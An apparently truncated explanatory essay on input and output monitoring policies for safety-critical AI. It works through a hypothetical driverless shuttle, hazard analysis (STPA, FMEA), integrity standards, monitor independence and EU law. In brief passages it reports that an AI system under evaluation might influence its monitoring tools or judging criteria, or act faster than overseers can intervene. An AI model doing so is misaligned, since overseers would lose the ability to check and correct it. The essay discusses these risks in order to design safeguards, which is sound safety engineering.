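# Policies on inputs and outputs for preventing unsafe scenarios in safety-critical AI systems

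## What would a guarantee that no unsafe scenario occurs consist of?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or unintended behaviour can kill or seriously injure people. Examples include aircraft autopilots, reactor controls, radiation therapy machines and driverless vehicles, and engineers are building machine-learned components into several of these. An input policy determines which inputs such a component may act on. An output policy determines which of its outputs may take effect and what replaces the rest. Engineers who write these policies usually begin by listing dangerous scenarios and then try to block each one. They would like to claim that no unsafe scenario will occur. Whether anyone can support that claim depends on what counts as a scenario, what lies between the AI component and the world, and how literally one takes the word "no".

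### Hazards, scenarios and harm

Harm here means death or injury. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also includes damage to property and the environment. Safety standards grade systems by how severe the worst outcome could be.

The *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas to one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material. Whether the release kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the position of the nearest city. The release counts as the hazard because designers can do something about it, while they can't control the wind. A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to enter. Flying is not a hazard, even though an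 aircraft in flight could crash, because an aircraft has to fly to serve its purpose.

A scenario is a sequence of situations and actions, and it is unsafe if it ends in harm. Every accident is preceded by a hazard, which does not always lead to an accident. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. The robot is in a hazardous state even when it hits nobody. A monitor, the component that applies an input or output policy while the system runs, has to act before the hazard causes harm, and preferably before the hazard arises.

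Safety differs from reliability, which is the probability that a component does what its specification requires. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson illustrates this with a pressure tank. Stronger walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. The textbook chapter adds a relief valve, which vents gas when the pressure climbs too far, whatever the cause, and so protects people even if the walls are thin.

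Accidents can also happen when no component has failed. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. This noise was normal, but the software treated it as touchdown, as its requirements prescribed, and shut off the engines too early. The legs and software both met their specifications, so better legs or better-tested software would not have saved the spacecraft. Similarly, a more accurate AI model is a more reliable component, but it may not make the system around it safer.

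### The monitoring arrangement

In the basic arrangement, sensors send their measurements to an input monitor, which passes on those that the AI component may act on. The AI component computes an output, such as a steering angle or a dose. An output monitor checks that output against its rules and, if it passes, sends it to actuators such as brakes, motors or valves. If either monitor rejects what it checks, a fallback takes over, either a fixed action, such as braking to a stop, or a simpler controller that engineers understand well.

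An output monitor can block an action before it runs, which *Safety Cases* (2024) calls runtime filtering, or stop the system after a bad action has begun, which it calls catch-and-contain. Catch-and-contain suits software whose mistakes are reversible. In a vehicle, the bad action may be the collision itself, so safety depends almost entirely on filtering.

Real designs add further parts. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen spreads, so that a human operator can see the danger. It has a human supervisor who can override the output, an input guard, and a monitor for both the inputs and the AI's internal activity. A separate safety function runs independently of these parts, so a fault in the guard or the monitor does not compromise the safety of the whole system. This design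 is limited because an independent conventional controller can work from structured measurements but may handle raw images unreliably, and images are often the reason for using AI.

The checks sit outside the learned component because it is hard to establish that the component itself is safe. Engineers normally come to trust software by understanding how it works and showing that it meets a specification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that this is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. For example, nobody can fully specify what "recognise a pedestrian" means in terms of pixels. The National Academies committee adds that engineers cannot inspect the inside of a large network for gaps, and that a model is untrustworthy on inputs its training data did not cover. "Covered" is itself hard to define, since almost every image has different raw pixels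 from every other. Small, deliberate changes to a photograph of a school bus led the network AlexNet to label it an ostrich.

The National Academies contrast a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems must achieve. The comparison is rough because the first rate is per image and the second is per hour. Still, a model with a thousandth of the ImageNet error rate would get five images in 100,000 wrong.

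An outside monitor has an easier task than the system it checks. Checking that a proposed path through traffic stays clear of every detected obstacle is much simpler than choosing a good path. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a highly assured guard for cases like this, where a result is hard to construct but simple to check. They also describe viability domains, which are regions of operation where the system stays safe and whose borders can be identified from a few external measurements. For example, operators can judge the state of a reactor core from flows, temperature, nuclear activity and pressures, without detailed sensing inside the core.

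*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) ranks redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly approaches to safety, well behind removing the hazard. Protective devices can also cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The criticism applies where designers could have removed a hazard but added a monitor instead. Some hazards of driving on public roads will remain, however, because vehicles have to share the roads with pedestrians.

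### A driverless shuttle with four scenarios

An imaginary driverless shuttle carries passengers through a town on a public road. Its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which it is designed to work, is daylight, mapped streets, speeds up to 30 km/h and no standing water. A learned driving model uses camera images to propose steering and speed. The shuttle's designers have listed four scenarios and written one rule for each, using a template from the *STPA Handbook*: if the hazard occurs, then do what prevents or limits the loss.

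| Scenario | Policy | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes hard | Output | If the gap is shorter than the shuttle needs to stop safely behind that vehicle, then replace the model's command with braking. |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van | Output | If a parked vehicle hides the pavement, then cap the speed so that the shuttle can stop within the distance at which a person could first appear. |
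| Low sun blinds a camera | Input | If glare fills a large part of the image, then withhold it from the model and brake to a stop using radar and laser ranging. |
| Water floods the road ahead | Input | If water of unknown depth covers the lane, then remove that stretch from the map the model may use and stop short of the water. |

The pedestrian rule depends on stopping distance. A vehicle at speed *v* that starts braking after a delay *t* and slows at a rate *a* stops within *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). If the delay is half a second and the shuttle slows by 4 metres per second every second, it needs 12 metres to stop from 29 km/h (8 metres per second). If a person could first appear 6 metres ahead, the output monitor must limit the speed to about 19 km/h.

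The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles group their requirements in a similar way. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has separate headings for critical traffic, ODD boundaries and failures. The braking vehicle and the pedestrian would fall under critical traffic, the flood under ODD boundaries and the blinded camera under failures. Another heading covers the "minimal risk manoeuvre", the regulation's counterpart to a fallback.

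### The four conditions

For these rules to guarantee that the shuttle harms nobody, four premises would have to be true. Their names are labels to keep the argument in order and do not refer to an established theory. Safety engineers discuss the same matters under many other headings.

1. Coverage: every course of events that could end in harm belongs to a scenario on the list.
2. Recognition: whenever a listed scenario begins, a monitor detects it in time.
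3. Response: at the moment of detection there is still an action that avoids harm, and the policy selects it.
4. Integrity: the monitor works as designed, nothing can bypass it, and its decision takes effect.

Bloomfield and Rushby ask that the steps of a safety argument be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims together entail the larger one. The four claims here meet this standard. Suppose the shuttle harmed someone. Coverage implies that the harm came about through a listed scenario, and recognition implies that a monitor detected that scenario in time. Response implies that the policy selected an action that avoids harm, and integrity implies that the action took effect. So nobody was harmed, which contradicts the supposition. All the difficulty lies in establishing the premises, because the argument fails if any one of them is false.

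Coverage fails if a power line falls across the street and no rule mentions live cables. The shuttle may then drive into the cable even though its monitors work perfectly. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this the weak stage even in aviation. They attribute all modern aircraft failures to shortcomings in validating the safety requirements, and none to software that departed from them. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the hazards of a fault in a single angle sensor "were not dealt with". The list is harder to complete for AI systems in open surroundings because, as *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) observes, designers may have only partly specified the environment, or may not know it at all.

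However, rules about hazards cover more than rules about particular sequences of events, so they can cover causes that nobody foresaw. Dulac and colleagues note that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting each way in which a ship might sink. Similarly, a rule that keeps the shuttle clear of any solid object covers both fallen trees and runaway prams, provided the sensors detect them. The list must also include what the monitors do, because a needless emergency stop (a false block) can get the shuttle hit from behind.

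A monitor must recognise a hazard early enough for the system to respond. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists eight hazardous states for AI systems, one of which is operating faster than overseers can detect problems and intervene. For the shuttle, tenths of a second matter. If the delay in the pedestrian example grows from half a second to a full second, the shuttle covers 5.2 of the 6 metres before it begins to brake, and it hits the person at about 16 km/h. It has obeyed its cap of 19 km/h, and the monitor has detected the pedestrian, but too late. Leveson makes a related point that nobody would call the brakes faulty when a driver brakes too late.

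Even a perfect, timely alarm is useless if no safe action remains. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, contrasts a nuclear plant, which can rely on shutdown as a primary safety measure, with an aircraft, which often cannot shut its systems down in flight. The shuttle is more like the plant because it can usually stop, but stopping is unsafe on a level crossing or in rising water. Switching controllers does not always help either. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) warns that redundant software brings no benefit when it reads equally degraded data. If the shuttle's backup controller used the same sun-blinded camera, the input monitor would switch to a controller that also had no usable view of the road.

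Sometimes the safe action must come before the scenario has begun. If a person could emerge only 1 metre ahead, the stopping formula caps the shuttle's speed at about 5 km/h. At a higher speed, no response after the person appears would be enough. But a vehicle designed to assume the worst everywhere crawls past every parked car or, as the same paper notes of danger-avoiding approaches, constantly performs emergency stops. Safe actions can also conflict. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of automated train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is stopped at a platform but must open anywhere in an evacuation.

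Integrity concerns whether the monitor itself can fail or be tampered with. In a common-mode failure, one cause makes two supposedly separate components fail together. For example, if the driving model and its output monitor share a computer, one crash stops both. Leveson explains that nuclear engineers calculated very low accident probabilities by assuming that barriers governed by different physical principles fail independently. Replacing physical devices with software invalidates that assumption. Since the 1970s, computer security has required that a mechanism enforcing access rules run on every access request, resist tampering and bypassing, and be open to thorough analysis. A learned system under evaluation may also influence the monitoring tools or the criteria by which others judge it, a concern that *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also lists.

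### Three strengths of claim

People who say that a system "will not" cause an accident may mean claims of very different strength.

The most modest claim is that the listed scenarios will not occur under stated assumptions. For the shuttle, the claim might be that if the brakes deliver at least 4 metres per second squared, the delay never exceeds half a second and the sensors report the visible distance correctly, then the shuttle will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. Engineers can sometimes prove such a claim, but the proof covers only the listed scenario and holds only while the assumptions do, so it does not apply on an icy road. Nuclear engineers set comparable limits through design basis events, which are justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, chosen to represent an infinite set of possibilities. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that it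 may be difficult to list a set of events with adequate coverage for AI applications.

A bounded probability of harm is a broader claim, because it includes what goes wrong outside the list. The standard example is from aviation, a probability of catastrophic failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Assessors who make such a claim judge separately how rarely the system fails and how confident they are in that figure. The four conditions can also be expressed as probabilities. Harm requires at least one of them to fail, so the probability of harm cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities of failure, whether or not the failures are independent. If recognition fails in a way that could cause harm once in 10,000 hours, and each of the others once in a billion, the bound is still about one in 10,000 per hour. The probability that coverage fails is hard to estimate, because nobody has a record of how often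 unlisted scenarios occur.

Regulators ask for something of this second kind, though they usually express it in words rather than numbers. The United Nations regulation on driverless vehicles of 24 June 2026 requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A draft from January of that year, described in the same platform's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), also required systems to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, a standard that still allows for some accidents.

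Absolute absence means that no unsafe scenario will occur under any conditions, whether or not it was listed. Safety engineers do not offer this guarantee. The National Academies state that "there is no perfect safety", and *Safety* calls a full guarantee impossible for any nontrivial system, because even a formal proof can rest on wrong assumptions about the environment or on incomplete requirements. To guarantee absolute absence, the shuttle's designers would need a complete list of the unsafe scenarios that could occur in the actual world, and monitors that never err. Otherwise, the surest way to enforce the safety constraints may be not to operate the system at all, as *Engineering a Safer World* says of safety constraints in general.

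## How does the possibility of deaths classify a system, and what does monitoring change?

Engineers decide how often a system may fail based on the harm its worst credible failure could cause. They have to judge which failures are credible, excluding those that would take an absurd chain of coincidences. They then grade the severity of the harm, and that grade determines how much care and evidence the design needs. Adding a monitor usually doesn't make the harm less severe, but it can change which part of the system has to meet the strict requirement.

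### Severity and integrity levels

MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard of the United States Department of Defense, has four severity categories for mishaps. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death or a permanent total disability, and critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability or put three or more people in hospital. A marginal mishap could make someone miss at least a day of work, and a negligible one could cause only lesser injuries. The categories also have thresholds for environmental and financial damage, so a loss of $10 million counts as catastrophic even without injuries. A mishap that could kill one person is catastrophic whatever the probability. Engineers assess probability separately and combine it with severity in a matrix, where even an improbable catastrophic mishap counts as a medium risk.

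Civil aviation sets a higher bar for "catastrophic". In American and European certification of large aeroplanes, the word describes a failure condition that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A failure that would kill only a few of the people on board is "hazardous", one grade lower. Its probability limit is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, compared with 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure. Regulators derived the 10⁻⁹ limit roughly, from accident history. Large aircraft had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators divided that rate among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions to get the limit for each.

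IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, grades safety functions rather than accidents. Each safety function brings a machine into a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. Engineers estimate how often that event would occur without the function and compare that rate with the rate they can tolerate. The gap between the two rates determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL).

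| Level | Functions that act at most once a year: probability of failing when needed | Functions that act more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns of figures describe similar risks. If a machine needs a function once a year and the function fails one time in ten, a hazardous event occurs about once in ten years. Ten years is about 88,000 hours, so the rate is roughly 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 1 in the right-hand column. These figures apply mainly to hardware, which breaks at random. Software fails because of design mistakes, so for software the SIL determines which development and testing methods the team has to use.

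Carmakers use ISO 26262, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes as a version of IEC 61508 for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. ISO 26262 has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers grade each hazardous event on three scales: severity (S1 to S3), exposure to the driving situation in which the event would be dangerous (E1 to E4), and controllability, or how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm (C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest). Adding the three digits gives the same result as the standard's table. A sum of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

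### The shuttle's level

Suppose the shuttle's driving system fails to brake although a pedestrian has stepped into the road. The grading under ISO 26262 runs as follows.

1. Severity: a vehicle travelling at up to 30 km/h can kill a pedestrian. This makes the event S3, the grade for life-threatening and fatal injuries.
2. Exposure: the shuttle spends most of its working day on streets with people on the pavement. Any situation that takes up more than a tenth of operating time is E4.
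3. Controllability: the shuttle has no driver, and few pedestrians could jump clear in time. C3 applies when fewer than 90 percent of the people involved could avoid the harm.
4. Level: 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is level D.

With an attentive driver who could brake in time in 99 percent of cases, the event would be rated C1 and would drop to level B. Removing the driver therefore raises the requirement on the machine. ISO covers this situation in a separate specification, ISO/TS 5083. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, it extends the principles of ISO 26262 to vehicles in which the driver is no longer the fallback.

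Driving into floodwater could also kill the passengers, who could do nothing to prevent it, but streets on the route are flooded for less than 1 percent of the operating time. That is exposure class E2, which brings the sum to 8, or level B. Since the same driving system controls the shuttle in both events, it has to meet the higher level, D, unless the designers separate the functions. Both events are catastrophic under MIL-STD-882E, but the death of one pedestrian would not be catastrophic under aviation's definition.

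ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a crashed computer or a programming error. A model that runs exactly as built but overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat has no fault in this sense, so the standard does not cover this typical failure of learned models. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 covers such "functional insufficiencies" and describes how ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI, works alongside both standards. Under ISO/PAS 8800, published as *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), engineers allocate some of the vehicle's safety requirements to the AI system. If the AI system cannot meet these requirements, the engineers may have to revise the vehicle's safety concept.

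### Grading the role of the AI

*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), an identical edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. It gives an example scheme that classifies AI by usage level, which describes what the AI does, and by technology class, which describes how far engineers can assure it.

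| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, can make decisions automatically | A learned model that alone decides when to brake for a pedestrian |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, makes no automatic decisions | A learned diagnostic that reports a fading sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A learned tool that sets the thresholds of the braking rule |
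| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A learned tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A driving model whose bad proposals trigger an independent monitor |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer that predicts passenger numbers |

A component belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. Class II components need additional methods, such as extra testing, to fill the gaps in those standards. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. One component can contain elements of several classes. The C++ libraries beneath a neural network may be Class I, while TR 5469 describes the deep learning model as more likely to be Class II or III.

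At levels A1 to C, the scheme has a route for Class I and Class II components but none for Class III, and the model must finish learning before it enters service. Level D is open to all three classes, even to models that keep learning in service. It is the easiest level to accept because the safety argument contains no claim about the model's behaviour. Engineers only have to show that the model cannot interfere with the safety function, for example because a hypervisor (software that keeps programs on one computer apart) separates the two. Conventional methods are enough to check this separation.

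The hydrogen forecasts in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* could be classified as level D, because a conventional controller shuts the system down when the gas reaches 4 percent in air, the lowest concentration that can burn, whatever the AI predicts. That classification is questionable because the forecasts should let operators act early and avoid the emergency shutdown, and TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, meaning how often that system has to act. Operators who trust a wrong forecast might wait until the shutdown is the only protection left. The AI and the shutdown controller also use the same sensors, so a failed sensor could give both wrong data.

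The same difficulty is greater for the shuttle's driving model. Without a monitor, the model is at level A1. An independent monitor moves it to level C, because each dangerous proposal from the model is a demand on the monitor. To argue for level D, the designers would have to show that the monitor meets its target even if the model errs constantly.

TR 5469 is guidance, and its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will add requirements. Engineers are to use part 1 with the functional safety standards that already apply to their product, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute. *New Work Item Proposal*, from BSI, the British standards body, describes part 2 as guidance and says a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. Part 3 will contain examples. In March, ISO (2026) listed all three parts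 among its newly registered committee drafts, which are early versions that circulate within a technical committee. The comment period for part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In October 2026 the hydrogen paper still called the series a committee draft.

### Whether people can step in

Usage levels leave out whether anyone could notice a mistake and correct it in time. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) makes this central to a classification schema that draws on research into industrial accidents. An analyst first lists the targets, the things the AI's output controls. In a chemical plant, the target could be the signal to a valve, the flow through the valve or the reaction downstream. Each has consequences that an analyst might miss by looking only at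 the others.

The analyst then records four indicators. Time delay is the order of magnitude of the time between an output and its effect. Observability runs from 0, for a complete black box, to 5, for a system whose inner workings anyone can follow. Human attention is how much time an operator spends on the AI when nothing seems wrong. Correctability, also scored from 0 to 5, is high if an operator can switch the AI off without disruption or if a backup can take over quickly. The shuttle would score badly on most of these because its commands take effect within a fraction of a second, the neural network that processes its camera images is close to a black box, and nobody on board watches the road. Its correctability would be low if the learned model were the only controller, since nobody could safely switch it off in motion, but a separate braking controller would raise the score considerably.

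For each target, the analyst also estimates the maximum damage by imagining a malicious person controlling it. Complex interactions and tight coupling between components increase the risk of an accident that operators cannot understand as it unfolds. A shuttle in town traffic would probably rate high on both, and that combination receives the schema's worst grade, "catastrophic".

Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that these estimates are rough. They put the maximum damage from a robot vacuum cleaner's movements at a few hundred dollars, but later added a footnote about a similar robot that became tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, whom paramedics had to free. They also describe how three people could rate a component that controls cooling in a nuclear plant differently, depending on which safeguards they assume will work. One assumes a backup will work and expects a lost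 day of production, another assumes the backup will fail and expects the loss of the core, and a third assumes the containment will fail too and expects harm to millions.

Based on the schema, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend conventional (non-AI) safeguards and human oversight for targets with high damage potential, which would include anything that can kill. Where effects follow quickly and people can't observe the system well, they recommend adding an oversight component or a monitoring protocol. A system that operators can neither correct nor take offline should have a non-AI backup. If significant harm could reach bystanders or future generations, they consider an ethics committee "absolutely necessary". They also advise designing security measures as if some AI systems, including those trained by reinforcement learning, were weak human adversaries.

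Although none of these measures is called an input or output policy, the non-AI safeguard and the oversight component could be output monitors, and the backup is a fallback. The recommendations do not include criteria for when any of them should intervene. The clearest output policy is for a case where no lives were at stake. Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted hate speech on Twitter in 2016 after users manipulated it, even though it had scripted responses for controversial topics. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest that a person should have checked each message before Tay sent it. Nobody could check a shuttle's steering commands this way, so a machine has to do it.

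### Moving the requirement to the monitor

Under ISO 26262, engineers grade a hazardous event as if the system had no internal safety mechanisms, so the pedestrian event stays at level D even after they add a monitor. But they can change which component has to meet level D. The standard permits decomposition, in which two sufficiently independent components share a requirement. At the extreme, one component meets the requirement at level D and the other needs only ordinary quality management. The shuttle's designers could assign the rule "never go faster than the shuttle can stop in the visible distance" to the output monitor and its braking fallback at level D, and develop the learned model under ordinary quality management.

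MIL-STD-882E works in a similar way but gives less credit. Software that controls a potentially catastrophic hazard on its own gets the strictest criticality rating. The rating drops one step if redundant, independent mechanisms guard against each hazardous condition and the software cannot complete a command alone.

IEC 61508 makes it possible to calculate the benefit. Suppose that the driving model, left alone, would cause a fatal collision once in 20,000 hours of driving, and that the tolerable rate is once in 10 million hours. Without a monitor, the model would have to become 500 times safer. With an independent monitor that misses no more than 1 in 500 of the model's dangerous commands, it can stay as it is:

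1/20,000 per hour × 1/500 = 1/10,000,000 per hour

If the shuttle drives 4,000 hours a year, the monitor has to step in about once in five years. A function that acts this rarely and fails 1 time in 500 belongs to SIL 2. (Whether anyone can demonstrate such rates by testing is a separate problem.)

If engineers do not develop a controller as a safety-related system, the standard also bars them from claiming that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, however well it performs. Improving the model beyond that limit does not change the calculation, so the monitor has to supply the rest of the risk reduction.

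The monitor must be more reliable if the model errs more often. If the model makes a potentially fatal mistake every 100 hours, the monitor must act 40 times a year and may miss only 1 in 100,000 of these mistakes. For functions that act this often, IEC 61508 uses failures per hour instead of failures per demand. If the monitor broke, the model would issue a dangerous command within days, possibly before anyone noticed the fault, so the monitor's dangerous failures must stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3.

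Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the model and the monitor fail independently. Suppose that, in the original example, 1 percent of the model's dangerous commands are caused by a fault that also disables the monitor, such as the failure of a camera that both systems use. The combined rate is then about one fatal collision in 1.7 million hours, six times the tolerable rate.

One objection is that monitoring only shifts the safety requirement to the monitor, which must detect the pedestrian, and the fallback, which must stop the shuttle. If only a neural network can distinguish a pedestrian from a shadow, the monitor needs one too. TR 5469 allows this, provided that engineers justify how independent the monitor is of the main system. But such a monitor carries out the safety function, so the system again has an AI component at level A1.

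The usual reply is that the monitor and the fallback are easier to assure than the AI, because checking a proposed action is easier than choosing one. Engineers can fully specify how the monitor compares the shuttle's speed with the visible distance, and test the code against that specification. They can also analyse a braking controller with conventional methods. TR 5469 supports this approach in general terms, since it ranks an architecture that tolerates failures above improving the AI's quality alone.

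*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a runtime monitor for AI in cars can serve as a verifiable safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and so offer a defensible path to certification. Its framework, FAME, links safety goals to formal specifications, which the monitor checks while the AI runs, and logs the results. The claim about certification is the developers' own assessment, and the log can't show a pedestrian the sensors missed.

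The reply works well for the shuttle's speed cap if radar or laser ranging can measure the visible distance. It is weaker for the flood rule, because judging from a distance whether water is 5 or 50 centimetres deep may require a learned model. The designers could use a cruder rule that stops the shuttle short of any surface the laser scanner cannot confirm as dry road. That rule would be easier to assure, but it would also stop the shuttle for harmless puddles.

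### Safety components in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems by legal category instead of failure rate. It defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. As adopted, the Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that certain EU product laws require an outside body to assess, or if it is itself such a product. AI safety components are also high-risk if they are used in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs and make it possible for people to oversee and stop the system. The Act lists backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to make a system robust.

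Adding a monitor does not automatically take an AI component out of this category. The component may no longer perform a safety function, but its failure could still endanger people if the monitor misses it. A monitor that uses machine learning would itself be a safety component. A monitor that follows only rules written by people probably falls outside the Act, because the recitals exclude such software from the definition of AI. Product safety law still applies to it.

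In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal, July 2026, cited in *ARC-2*, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for areas such as traffic management and utilities now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

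Few of these duties would apply to the shuttle directly. Under the Act, the European Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for road vehicles, aircraft, trains and ships under each sector's own laws. The shuttle's designers would therefore have to satisfy the EU's vehicle approval rules, including the 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles.

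## How are hazardous scenarios listed, and how can one estimate what is missing?

The coverage condition requires every course of events that could end in harm to belong to a scenario on the list. The shuttle's designers could quickly think up their four scenarios, but they would have no reason to believe that the list was complete. Hazard analysis methods make the search systematic, so that other engineers can review it and find gaps. These methods cannot prove that the list is complete, but statistics can give a rough estimate of how much is missing.

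### Starting from failures

In fault tree analysis, engineers start from a harmful event and work backwards through its causes, joining them with "and" and "or". For example, the shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian if its sensors miss the person, or its computer crashes, or both of its brake circuits fail. If each circuit fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail once in 100 million uses. If the sensors miss one pedestrian in 10,000, the tree shows that better brakes would hardly help.

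Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. Engineers take each component, list the ways it can fail and trace the effects. A laser scanner can stop sending data, report distances that are too long, or freeze on its last measurement. Missing data is easy to notice, but a frozen scanner may keep showing an empty road after someone has stepped into it.

Both methods work well for parts that break, but less well when every part works and the combination is dangerous. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* sets both aside for this reason. Some teams also start from an existing list of hazards, such as the one in an annex to the EU's machinery directive. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, compiled a similar list for AI from the literature. Their "AI hazards" are root causes, such as a poorly specified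 operating domain or overfitting to the training data, rather than hazardous states of the whole system. A team can use such a list to check for known problems, but the list will omit any hazard that nobody has written down.

### From a loss to a rule

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that the *STPA Handbook* teaches, treats accidents as a problem of inadequate control, whether or not anything has broken. It has four steps:

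1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They invert each hazard to get a safety constraint.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. They examine each command for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard.
4. They look for reasons why a controller might give a hazardous command, or why a safe command might have no effect.

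The handbook recommends listing no more than seven to ten hazards and describing them without naming components. A team that lists "brake failure" as a hazard has already settled on one cause and may overlook others, such as working brakes that receive their command too late.

For the third step, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four kinds of hazardous command. A controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe one, give a command too early or too late, or stop it too soon or apply it too long. Reviewers can check that the team considered all four for every command. Each entry names the controller, the command and the context. In an example from *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023), a computer commands a shift into park while the vehicle is moving. The context is essential because the same command is harmless in a stationary vehicle.

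For the shuttle, the loss is a person's death or injury. One hazard is that the shuttle travels too fast to stop within the distance at which a pedestrian could first appear. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that the shuttle must always be able to stop within that distance. The most relevant command is braking.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The driving model does not brake as the shuttle approaches a parked van above the safe speed. |
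| Given when it is unsafe | The model brakes hard on a clear road with a bus close behind. |
| Too early or too late | The model begins to brake only after a person has stepped out. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The model releases the brakes while the shuttle is still above the safe speed. |

Braking hard in front of a bus falls under a different hazard, being too close to another vehicle. If the team had not listed that hazard, the exercise would have revealed the omission.

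In the fourth step, the analysts ask why the shuttle might not slow down for the van. The model may fail to recognise that the van hides the pavement, or the distance measurement may reach the computer late. Late data matter because the shuttle keeps moving in the meantime. If *d* is the measured distance at which a person could first appear and *s* is the age of that measurement, the output monitor can require

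*v*(*s* + *t*) + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration. For a person who could appear 6 metres ahead, a fresh measurement gives the same limit as before, about 19 km/h. If the measurement is 0.2 seconds old, the limit drops to about 17 km/h. At 19 km/h the shuttle would need roughly 7 metres to stop and would have only 6.

The monitor can check this condition many times a second from the wheel speed, the laser scanner and a time stamp. The check does not depend on why the model failed to slow down, but it can fail if *d*, *v* or *a* is wrong, for example because of a frozen scanner or an icy road.

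### Testing monitors derived from STPA

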